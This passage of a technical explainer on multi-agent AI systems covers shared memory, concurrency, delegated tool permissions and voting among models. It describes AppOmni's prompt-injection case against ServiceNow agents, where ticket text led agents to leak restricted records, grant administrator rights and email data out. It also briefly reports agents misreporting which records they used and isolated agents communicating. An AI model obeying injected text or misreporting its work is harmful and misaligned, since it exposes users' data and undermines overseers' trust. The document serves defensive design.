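| Provenance collapse: nobody can tell where a fact came from | An agent finds a fact with no writer, source or date | Provenance: each record names its writer, its source and the records it builds on |

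The design has four scopes. A record can be visible to one agent, to a team of agents, to everyone in the customer's company, or only under a special policy.

### One fact from writing to retrieval

In the shop example, an ordering agent stored an expected delivery date of 5 May for the headphones, but they were out of stock and arrived on 11 May. A courier agent now has to correct the memory.

1. The courier agent sends the sentence "Order 512: delivery date 11 May" and sets who may read it. It can add the same fact in three parts: the subject (order 512), the field (delivery date) and the value (11 May). MemClaw takes the writer's identity from the agent's access key, so one agent cannot sign as another.
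2. Before saving, MemClaw compares the sentence with existing records and rejects it if it is nearly identical to one of them.
3. After saving, a separate process looks for another record with the same subject and field but a different value. If the field can have only one value, the process marks the older record as outdated and links the new one to it.
4. Later, a refund agent searches for the delivery date. MemClaw's design is to find records with a similar meaning, remove those the agent may not read, leave out replaced facts, add each record's origin, and return the rest in order of relevance.

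The second and third steps can work against each other, as the test of the live service showed.

### What the test found

Margalit and colleagues built an open test program, ArgusFleet, and ran it against MemClaw on 30 May 2026. In the access test, four teams of six agents stored eight secrets, four meant for a whole team and four for a single agent. Every agent then tried to find every secret. MemClaw should have blocked 164 of the 192 attempts, but it returned the secret in 72 of those 164, or 44 percent. It also failed to return the secret in 4 of the 28 attempts by agents entitled to see it.

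These counts would fit a search that showed each team's secret to all 18 outsiders and hid each private secret even from its owner. But the study doesn't break the counts down this way, and in another of its tests 80 searches by outsiders found nothing. ArgusFleet also used one company-wide key for these searches and identified the team only by naming it in each request, so agents with their own keys might have seen less.

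MemClaw had a clearer fault in direct lookups, where an agent fetches a record by its identifier. The software identified which agent was making the request, but checked only that the agent and the record belonged to the same company. An agent without permission to read other teams' records could therefore fetch them. MemClaw's operators fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, which did not cover search, all 36 forbidden lookups failed and all 36 permitted lookups across teams succeeded.

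The contradiction test used 200 pairs of conflicting facts. In the 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both facts, it always marked the older one as outdated, within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates, so it resolved only 49 percent of the conflicts overall. The duplicate check is especially likely to reject a correction, because "Order 512: delivery date 5 May" and "Order 512: delivery date 11 May" are almost the same sentence. The refund agent would then keep reading 5 May. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates when a fact comes in three parts. The test's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, so real agents may lose fewer corrections.

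The other results were better. Teammates found a new fact in 117 of 120 attempts, and probably missed it in the other three because similar facts ranked higher. In a smaller test, each of eight facts was searchable as soon as MemClaw had saved it. Saving typically took 1.8 seconds, but under load the slowest 1 percent of writes took more than 19 seconds. ArgusFleet also traced all 50 chains of four linked records back to their start and identified the right writer at every step. Earlier runs had lost parts of chains by exceeding MemClaw's limit of ten writes per second.

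The same group built MemClaw and ArgusFleet. It published its logs and reported the failures prominently, which makes the good results more believable. Still, the test used one customer account, did not compare MemClaw with another memory service, and did not include determined attempts to break in.

### When the latest entry should not win

In MemClaw's contradiction test, the newer fact always replaced the older one. This works for updating a customer's address after a move, but works badly when the writers differ in authority. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent reads a company's official approval policy, while another writes down the old rule from an outdated note. If the second agent writes last, the old rule replaces the current one. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory that uses a latest-wins rule, but specifies that the rule only follows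 time order and does not establish which fact is true.

The rule can still be useful. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) reports a test on 68 questions in which conflicting facts appeared in a visible order. Taking the latest fact raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 19.1 percent with ordinary retrieval to 55.9 percent.

LatticeMind instead ranks facts by their source. When it tracks a software project, it gives the most weight to facts backed by code changes and urgent fixes, less to those backed by configuration files, and the least to observations already marked as stale. It compares dates only if two facts have equally strong evidence, and a language model breaks any remaining ties. The losing fact stays in memory, marked as contested or superseded.

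LatticeMind also correctly answered 97 percent of 75 questions that had conflicting evidence, compared with 61 percent for a majority vote and 63 percent for a single agent. That test hid the sources' names, so the result is better evidence for comparing conflicting claims explicitly than for ranking them by source. On histories of real software projects, LatticeMind scored 0.51, lower than the 0.61 for a plain summary written by a model, perhaps because it failed to pick up some facts in the first place.

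A memory can also keep both facts and flag the conflict. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this when two claims have similar scores. Their program, CRT, calculates each score without a language model:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3.

Recency starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. Evidence is up to 0.90 for a database record and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim. Trust is the agent's past accuracy in that subject, starting at 0.5. CRT ignores an agent's stated confidence, since an agent could otherwise win any dispute by overstating it. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the existing fact stays active and the new one is kept as an unresolved alternative.

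Suppose an agent with no track record contradicts a database record without evidence, and the agent that stored the record has no track record either:

| Age of the database record | Its score | Score of the new claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.70 | 0.60 | The database record stays |
| 1 day | 0.63 | 0.60 | CRT keeps both |
| 3 days | 0.51 | 0.60 | The new claim wins |

With the default settings, an unsupported claim can therefore replace a correct database record after a few days. A delivery date does not become less true with age, so the shop should give recency little or no weight for such facts.

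CRT made fewer wrong replacements than a latest-wins rule, but it decided far fewer cases. On a set of 495 questions, 3.9 percent of its decisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one, compared with 12.2 percent for latest-wins. CRT decided 21 percent of the questions, and latest-wins 89 percent. On a larger artificial test, wrong replacements made up 12.7 percent of decisions with CRT and 23.3 percent with latest-wins. If undecided cases count as errors, latest-wins was more accurate on both tests. Jlassi and colleagues therefore recommend CRT where a wrong fact does much more harm than a delay.

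Someone still has to settle the flagged conflicts, and leaving that to whichever model reads the memory next gives unpredictable results. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested cases in which stored instructions required an irreversible action that the user's remembered wishes forbade. GPT-OSS-20B followed the user's wishes in 72 percent of runs, while Llama-3.3-70B followed the instructions in 97 percent.

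A person should settle conflicts like these, but could not keep up if the memory flagged four fifths of all disagreements. The shop might use the latest entry for a customer's preferred contact method, rank sources for delivery dates, and ask an employee about permissions and large payments.

### The deadline that changed

All these rules apply to two claims about the same thing. A different error arises when an agent bases one record on another that has since changed:

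| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Deadline record | Plan record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the deadline and the plan | | 14 June, version 3 | Version 1 |
| 10:02 | | Moves the deadline | 7 June, version 4 | Version 1 |
| 10:05 | Saves a plan for 14 June | | 7 June, version 4 | Version 2 |

Optimistic concurrency, which Cursor used for its task list, would not prevent this if it checks only the record the agent is saving. Nobody else has changed the plan, so A's save succeeds, and the plan misses the new deadline by a week.

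*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that sits between agents and their shared records and logs which version of each record an agent has read. When the agent tries to save something, S-Bus compares every version in that agent's log with the current one. Agent A's log lists version 3 of the deadline, but the current version is 4, so S-Bus rejects the plan, and Agent A has to read the new deadline and try again. S-Bus does the check and the save under one lock, so the deadline cannot change between them.

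Khan tested this with four agents designing a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one part and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves went through even though something the agent had read had since changed. With it on, none of 638 did. But in each run S-Bus rejected about 15 saves and accepted 16, so the protection almost doubled the number of attempts. PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used databases, were equally safe when Khan added software that checked the same reads. The advantage of S-Bus is that the agents need no extra code to declare what they have read.

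The check that prevents outdated saves did not measurably improve the work. In 600 runs where each agent had its own record, a language model judge rated every result coherent, with or without the check. When four agents all wrote to one record, the judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Without the check, agents overwrote most of each other's contributions, which left fewer to conflict.

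S-Bus also misses some of the information agents rely on. In coding tasks, agents freshly read the shared record in the same step for only 26.1 percent of their references to shared records. For the rest, they relied on text already in the conversation. The log catches many of these cases because it keeps earlier reads for the whole session, but Khan estimates that it covers less than 70 percent of actual uses. If A learned the deadline from another agent's message, there would be no read to log. A could also fetch the new deadline but still plan around the old one in its context, and S-Bus would accept the save.

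### Consistency models

A consistency model defines when, and in what order, one participant's changes to a memory become visible to the others. Under a strict model, every agent that reads the deadline after B changes it sees 7 June, while under a looser one some agents may still see 14 June for a while. Computer architects have precise consistency models for processors that share memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues complained in March 2026 that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. They divided the problem into two parts: when and in what order agents see updates, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated records when it reads them.

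By June, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) had offered an answer to the first part. It defines five levels of consistency, each of which keeps the protections of the level below. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this as the first formal consistency hierarchy for such systems.

| Level | Additional failure it prevents |
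|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | An agent saves work based on a value that changed while it was writing |
| 2 | An agent's work survives after the system has withdrawn a result it was based on |
| 3 | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended |
| 4 | An agent calls a tool that the system removed after the agent had chosen it |

The deadline case is a failure at level 0. If *r*<sub>A</sub> is the time when A reads a value, and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the times when A and B save, the failure occurs when

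*r*<sub>A</sub> < *w*<sub>B</sub> < *w*<sub>A</sub>

and B's new value differs from the one A read. In the example, A reads at 10:00, B saves at 10:02 and A saves at 10:05.

Khan used a program verifier, which checks every step of a proof by computer, to show that software for detecting these failures matches the formal definitions. Khan also verified software for preventing them, but has not tested all of it with live models. Level 1 has had the most testing. Level 2 worked in all 120 live sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan, while levels 3 and 4 have run only in small test programs. One level 1 method used only about 8 percent more tokens on one workload, although locking raised costs by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude.

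The proofs do not cover the second part of the problem, whether B was right to change the deadline. Level 1 can ensure that A's plan takes account of the change to 7 June, but not that the change was correct. Not every violation matters. Khan checked how often a changed value would have altered an agent's decision, and the share of cases ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the agent's role.

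### What a reviewer can reconstruct

A reviewer can use MemClaw's records to find out who wrote a fact, when they wrote it and which fact it replaced. It is less certain that the records would correctly link a conclusion to its sources. ArgusFleet supplied those links itself, so its perfect score shows that MemClaw preserves them, but not that real agents would record them correctly.

Tracing a false fact forward is even harder. If the courier agent confused two orders, the shop needs to find every refund and summary based on the wrong date. Ding and colleagues found that shared memories rarely offer a way to do this, or to withdraw everything that agents derived from a bad record.

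The history of a fact also does not show who acted on it. In the deadline case, the records show that B changed the date at 10:02 and A saved the plan at 10:05, but not whether A ignored the new date or never received it. The shop should look at A's reasoning in the first case and at how the memory delivers updates in the second.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, measured how often missing evidence of this kind prevents a judgment. They collected 398 pairs of runs in which one run met a requirement, such as cancelling an order after losing approval for it, and the other broke it. From each pair they removed one kind of evidence, such as whether the agent had received an update, whether its action depended on that update, or whether it had authority to act. In 328 pairs (82 percent), the two runs' remaining records were identical, so no reviewer could have told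 them apart. Restoring the evidence made 321 of those pairs distinguishable again.

A log like S-Bus's supplies one of these missing pieces, because it shows which version an agent received, but it does not show whether the agent used that version. The shop could check this in part by requiring each agent to list the records behind a decision when it saves the decision, then comparing that list with the read log. The comparison would catch an agent that listed a record it never fetched, but not one that fetched a record and falsely claimed to have used it. Such false claims seem to be common. When Khan asked agents which records they had used, a human checker rejected about half of the uses they reported.

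## ServiceNow's agents: tool access when one agent can call another

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to run their IT help desks, and it sells AI agents that can call on one another for help. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that, under the default settings, text in a help-desk ticket could lead one agent to enlist another and expose or change records that the ticket's author had no right to see. A false fact in a shared memory such as MemClaw does harm only when an agent acts on it, but an agent with tools can send an email or overwrite a record immediately.

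### How an agent gets access to a tool

A tool call usually passes through four stages. First, the model's context contains a description of the tool, with its name, purpose and the information a call must include. The model can then write a request such as "refund order 512, $80". Next, the surrounding program adds a credential, such as an access token (a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of certain permissions). The token never needs to appear in the model's context. Finally, the service that holds the data checks whether the token permits the action.

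Hiding a tool's description from one agent gives little protection if a second agent has the tool and will use it on request. Telling a model never to refund more than $100 is also weak protection, because a clever message may get it to ignore the instruction, so the program or the service has to enforce the limit. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a monitor outside the model that checks every operation that moves data, including emails, memory writes and the creation of new agents.

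Many systems have no such limits. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, even those the current task doesn't need. The developer of an ordinary app knows what it will do, so they can list the permissions it needs. But an agent's task changes with every prompt, and the person writing the prompt may know nothing about security.

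### Whose rights apply

Suppose agent A asks agent B to change a record. B could act with the rights of the person who started the task, with its own, or with A's. All three can occur in ServiceNow:

| Rights that B uses | ServiceNow setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | "Dynamic user", the default | An administrator's full rights can reach every agent in the chain |
| B's own | "AI user", an account with fixed roles | People can get B to do things they may not do themselves |
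| A's | B is a dynamic user, and A runs as an AI user | The system checks A's account, so the person's own limits no longer count |

The third case follows from a rule in ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. The platform checks each agent's access list against the identity of the component directly before it, which may not be the person who started the task.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of the second case. An employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because its own account has access. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, the failure occurs when

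(person, database) ∉ *R* but (agent, database) ∈ *R*.

A stricter rule would let B do only what the person, A and B may all do:

rights = *R*<sub>person</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>B</sub>.

B could then contribute a skill but no additional rights. An orchestrator would need every right its workers use, which would make it the most dangerous component to mislead. ServiceNow offers a partial version called role filtering, in which an agent inherits one of the person's roles only if the agent's builder has approved that role.

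### What AppOmni found

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on business software, found that three defaults together let agents enlist each other. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery. ServiceNow put agents in the same team if they served the same chat channel, and made each new agent discoverable. An administrator who published two agents for unrelated jobs therefore connected them, often without knowing it.

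AppOmni describes a test with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent sorted tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. The test also used an account that could create tickets but could not read other people's. When the administrator asked for help with a ticket from that account, instructions in the ticket led the agents to copy a restricted ticket's contents to a place where the account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave an account administrator rights and sent data out by email.

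Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the sorting agent was less powerful only because its tools were more limited. Every permission check gave the correct result, because the administrator could open both tickets. The checks could not account for who had written the instruction.

The Hacker News (2025) reported the same defaults and ServiceNow's response. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents on the market, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni had a commercial interest, since on 19 November it announced a product to block such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, which makes the basic facts credible. AppOmni gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliably the attack works.

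### ServiceNow's reply and settings

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The agents did cooperate as the settings allowed, but the risky combination came from defaults that many administrators had never considered. Changing those defaults would therefore have protected more customers than changing the documentation.

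ServiceNow recommends several settings, most of them in ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, which it updated in September 2026:

- Use supervised mode for sensitive actions, so that a person has to approve them.
- Run agents as the dynamic user unless there is a specific need for an AI user.
- Apply role filtering to agents that run as the dynamic user.
- Give every agent an explicit list of who may start it. New customer installations block agents that have no list, but existing customers have to opt in.

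AppOmni also advises putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and monitoring what they do. It warns against turning on a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. The setting is off by default.

The access lists would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the administrator was allowed to start the agents. Role filtering might have helped, but roles are broad. An agent that sorts tickets has to read and update them, and a role that allows this will often give access to more than the ticket it is sorting.

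Tighter lists can also break useful workflows. ServiceNow requires the person to have access to every agent and tool attached to a workflow, even those a particular run does not use. Adding a payroll tool to a general help-desk workflow could make it fail for everyone without payroll access. An administrator might fix this by running the workflow as an AI user with broad rights, which would bring back the salary problem.

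### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an event at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. By Hardy's account, Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

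The compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the user and the system, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy considered having it reject certain file names, but the list of sensitive files would keep changing, and some users had good reasons to write in that directory. Tymshare then let programs switch explicitly between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

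Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without the right to the billing file would have no capability to hand over, and knowing the file's name would not help.

In Costello's test, the outsider wrote the ticket, and the agents got their authority from the administrator. The formal definition in the salary example does not cover this case, because the administrator could open the restricted ticket. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any agent whose legitimate authority an attacker redirects through injected text.

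*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces such a failure through a chain of agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the user's read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that the request began in an email.

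Language models are especially prone to this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as approved.

### Giving each task only the tools it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the rights its job requires. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions while doing ordinary tasks. Its system planned which tools to permit from the user's objective alone, before any outside text could influence the plan. A fixed program then compared every tool call with the plan.

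The plan cut the attacks' success rate by about 93 percent, but at least 15 percent of harmless tasks needed a tool that it left out. A shop that handled 1,000 refunds this way might have to send 150 or more to an employee or approve extra tools for them. With a simpler defence, in which a language model filters the tools, 6.5 percent of attacks succeeded and there was no measured loss of usefulness. Stricter checks lowered the success rate to 4.3 and 2.0 percent but appeared to block more harmless work. The simple filter is probably the better choice for most companies, with stricter checks for payments and similar actions.

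These results come from replaying runs of an older agent, against which 45.7 percent of the attacks succeeded without a defence. None succeeded against a newer agent in 20 live runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent. Stronger attacks may still work. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested 500 carefully designed attacks on each of four models in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55 percent succeeded against agents that chose each action after seeing the last result, and 79.05 percent against agents that first wrote a plan. A plan that only guides the model evidently gives much less protection than one that a separate program enforces.

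Limiting ServiceNow's agents to a list of tools might not have stopped the attack, because sorting a ticket can require tools for both reading and updating. Permissions would also have to specify which ticket the agents could use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends limits on specific operations and data, such as read-only access to certain rows. Under such limits, the sorting agents could read the new ticket and change its category, but instructions in its text could not make them read or change another ticket. However, someone has to define the limits for each kind of task or trust a model to infer them.

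### Rights that shrink with each delegation

When an agent passes part of its authority to another, the system can require the new grant to be no broader than the old one. Security researchers call this attenuation. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) writes γ′ ≤ γ if the grant γ′ allows nothing that γ forbids and keeps all of γ's conditions. If γ<sub>0</sub> is the first grant and the system checks every step, then

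γ<sub>n</sub> ≤ … ≤ γ<sub>1</sub> ≤ γ<sub>0</sub>,

so no agent further down the chain can exceed the first grant.

Suppose the shop lets an orchestrator refund up to $100 on order 512 before 5 p.m. The orchestrator gives the payment worker a limit of $80 and a deadline of 4 p.m. The worker can pass on a smaller limit but not a larger one. If delivery charges bring the refund to $85, the worker has to ask the orchestrator for a higher limit, although the shop would have allowed the payment. The delay from this extra request is the main drawback, since the checks are fast. In one system, verifying a delegation chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

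The proof does not help much if the first grant is too broad. In Costello's test the agents started with an administrator's rights and never exceeded them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography only prevents later agents from widening the initial permissions, which a model may itself have chosen.

Existing standards partly support giving a worker agent fewer permissions than the agent that calls it. OAuth is the usual way for people to let a program use their accounts without giving it their passwords. With an extension called token exchange, an agent can ask a central server for a token with narrower permissions for a worker, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains. Newer tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder create a narrower copy without contacting the server. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that token exchange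 can record who acted for whom but does not itself compute and enforce a reduction in permissions at each step. A draft extension by Li (2026) would let programs create subordinate tokens with fewer permissions.

A worker's rights also have to end when the original grant ends. If an employee cancels a task at noon, a worker that checked its permissions at 11 may keep working, and workers can keep running after someone shuts down their orchestrator. *AGENTCAP* (2026) addresses the first problem by checking every grant in the chain for cancellation each time it verifies a token, rather than reusing an earlier result.

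### Asking a person

Supervised mode can stop an attack that has passed every automatic check, but it takes people's time. If agents handle 200 tickets a day and make three changes to each, someone has to approve 600 actions. At 20 seconds each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the reviewer will probably soon stop reading the requests.

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) proposes requesting all of a workflow's permissions in a single approval. This reduces interruptions, but the person decides before the agent has read the material that might mislead it. Asking only about consequential actions, such as large payments, changes to users' roles and emails to outsiders, makes better use of people's attention.

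The approval request also needs enough context, because "Update ticket" looks routine even when the update would reveal another customer's data. An approver needs both the original goal and the exact action, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents. For Costello's attack, the request should also have shown which ticket the new text came from.

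### Separating agents that read from agents that act

The agent that reads outsiders' tickets cannot enlist the agent that edits records if the two are in different teams. An attacker who misleads the ticket-reading agent can then misuse only the tools in that agent's team. But agents can no longer help each other freely, which was the purpose of discovery. A ticket that asks for both a password reset and a new laptop might need a person to pass it between teams.

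The shop could keep some automatic cooperation by restricting what passes between its agents. The agent that reads customers' emails would have no payment tool, much as GitHub gives HydraFusion's reviewer no tools. It would send the payment agent only an order number and one of five reasons for a refund, so the payment agent would never read a customer's own words. The payment agent would still have to check that the order belonged to that customer, because a misleading email could cause the first agent to send the wrong number. Messages that fit none of the five reasons would go to an employee.

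Separation designed into a system also has to be checked while the system is running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated were communicating with each other.

### What MCP and A2A specify

Two protocols now cover many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. As of late 2026, both have rules about identity and permission, but neither fully defines delegated authority.

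Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to accept only tokens issued for that server. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. This prevents someone from using a calendar token to open the payroll system. However, the rule does not require the second token to carry fewer rights than the first, and it would not stop an agent from misusing a valid token.

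*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the July version, all of which apply established OAuth practice. One of them works against shrinking an agent's rights, because when the agent needs an extra permission partway through a task, the program should request the earlier permissions again along with the new one. A long task can therefore gradually collect more rights.

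A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. The specification requires agents to check permissions but leaves the rules for those checks to each agent's developer. An agent that lacks permission can pause its task and ask for authorization. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can also pause and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that the pause itself does not grant authorization. An approval also does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. Ghumare advises sending credentials directly to the agent that asked, because every agent in the chain could read credentials sent back through it.

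A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It also has no standard field for the operation that one agent wants another to perform. The receiving agent has to work this out from ordinary text, so a permission check lacks the tool name that it could compare with a list under MCP. AGNTCY suggests adding such a field through an extension, provided it can only narrow what the caller may already do. As of August 2026, no such extension was registered, so companies that connect their agents through A2A have to agree on these rules themselves.

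## Voting against debate: experiments on conflicting answers

Limits on tools can stop an agent from sending money, but they don't help a system decide which of two conflicting answers is right. In the refund example, one worker thought the 30-day limit had passed and another had found a delivery date only 27 days earlier. A system can settle such a conflict in several ways:

| Method | How it settles the conflict | What it needs |
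|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer wins | Answers that the system can match and count |
| Weighted vote | More accurate models get more say | An estimate of each model's accuracy |
| Judge | Another model picks the best answer | A judge that can recognise a good answer |
| Debate | The models read each other's answers and revise their own, usually before a vote | Extra calls to every model |
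| Synthesis | A model called an aggregator writes one new answer from all the others | An aggregator that can tell which parts are right |
| Outside check | A program runs the code or looks up the fact | Something to check against |
| Referral | A person decides | Someone with time and access to the evidence |

An outside check, if available, is usually the best choice. The shop can look up the delivery date in its orders table, which is better evidence than any number of votes. Most experiments compare the other methods on questions that the models have to answer without such a check.

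### What a vote can gain

Suppose three models each get 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time.

Now suppose that on half of the questions the models are either all right or all wrong. The vote is then right on 80 percent of those questions and 89.6 percent of the rest, an average of 84.8 percent, so the gain from voting is halved.

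A vote can even do harm if one model is much better than the others. If a specialist is right 95 percent of the time and two generalists 60 percent, the majority is right with probability

0.95 × (1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup>) + 0.05 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.816.

The specialist alone would have done far better. A weighted vote solves this. For independent voters, the best weight for a model with accuracy *p* is its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The specialist gets a weight of 2.94 and each generalist 0.41, so the two generalists can't outvote it. Eight generalists that agreed would outvote it, which is the right result if their errors are independent. But if the eight were copies of one model and usually made the same mistakes, the formula would give them far too much weight.

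The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that real groups fall short of this because voters who share misleading evidence will mostly be wrong together. Under more realistic assumptions, a large group's accuracy only approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way. If customers' messages are misleading in one case out of ten, a majority vote of a thousand models that read only the messages will still be wrong in about one case out of ten.

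### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

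Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, buying from a second supplier may therefore provide less protection against shared errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel. If *k* models vote and the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, the panel is worth about

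*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had a φ of 0.391 on the main test, so they were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more models like these could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure with 15 models. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. In most of these tests, the vote scored lower than the best single model:

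| Test | Models voting | Vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI, the same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the better of two explanations | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the best model is known only after the test. On MNLI, the vote beat the nine models' average of 67.5 percent by 4.5 points. A company that can't tell which model is best for its work may still gain from a vote, although it might gain more by testing the models on a few hundred of its own cases. Kohli also counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human readers as an error, though some of those answers may be reasonable readings.

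Even when votes were weighted using the correct answers, the standard methods of combining them closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each model family one vote, so that five models from one company can't outvote one each from two others. This should help when a single family dominates the panel and each family is right more often than not. It would probably not have helped in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, because models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. In that study, thirty estimates from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

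A vote can also use a threshold other than a simple majority. A shop might hold a payment for review if two of five models suspect fraud, because a short delay does less harm than a stolen refund. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error reduced the total loss by 13 percent compared with majority voting. Shared errors can change which threshold is best, so the shop should set it using the panel's actual record instead of assuming that the models err independently.

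### Tests with models from 2026

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Josef Chen tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in every possible group of three from a pool of 15. On average, a group's vote scored 2 points lower than the group's best member on a mixture of easier tests and 10 points lower on a harder one. Many groups combined a strong model with two weaker ones, as in the specialist example.

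Josef Chen also measured how often every model in a pool fails at once. No vote, router or cascade can answer those questions correctly, because each can only return an answer that some model gave. All 67 models in his largest pool failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so none of these methods could score above 94.8 percent. Some of these failures may be marking errors, since he had already corrected his automatic marking once.

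The ceiling also depends on the question format. In a multiple-choice test of 79 graduate-level science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. This supports the suspicion, raised by the router tests, that lucky guesses inflate the oracle's score on multiple-choice tests.

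Comparing models two at a time can't show this ceiling, or whether a vote will help. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, the rate expected if their errors were independent. The vote is right on three quarters of the questions if all three models fail together on the same quarter, but on only one quarter if each pair fails together on a different quarter. A company should therefore test the vote itself on questions with known answers.

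### Debate or vote?

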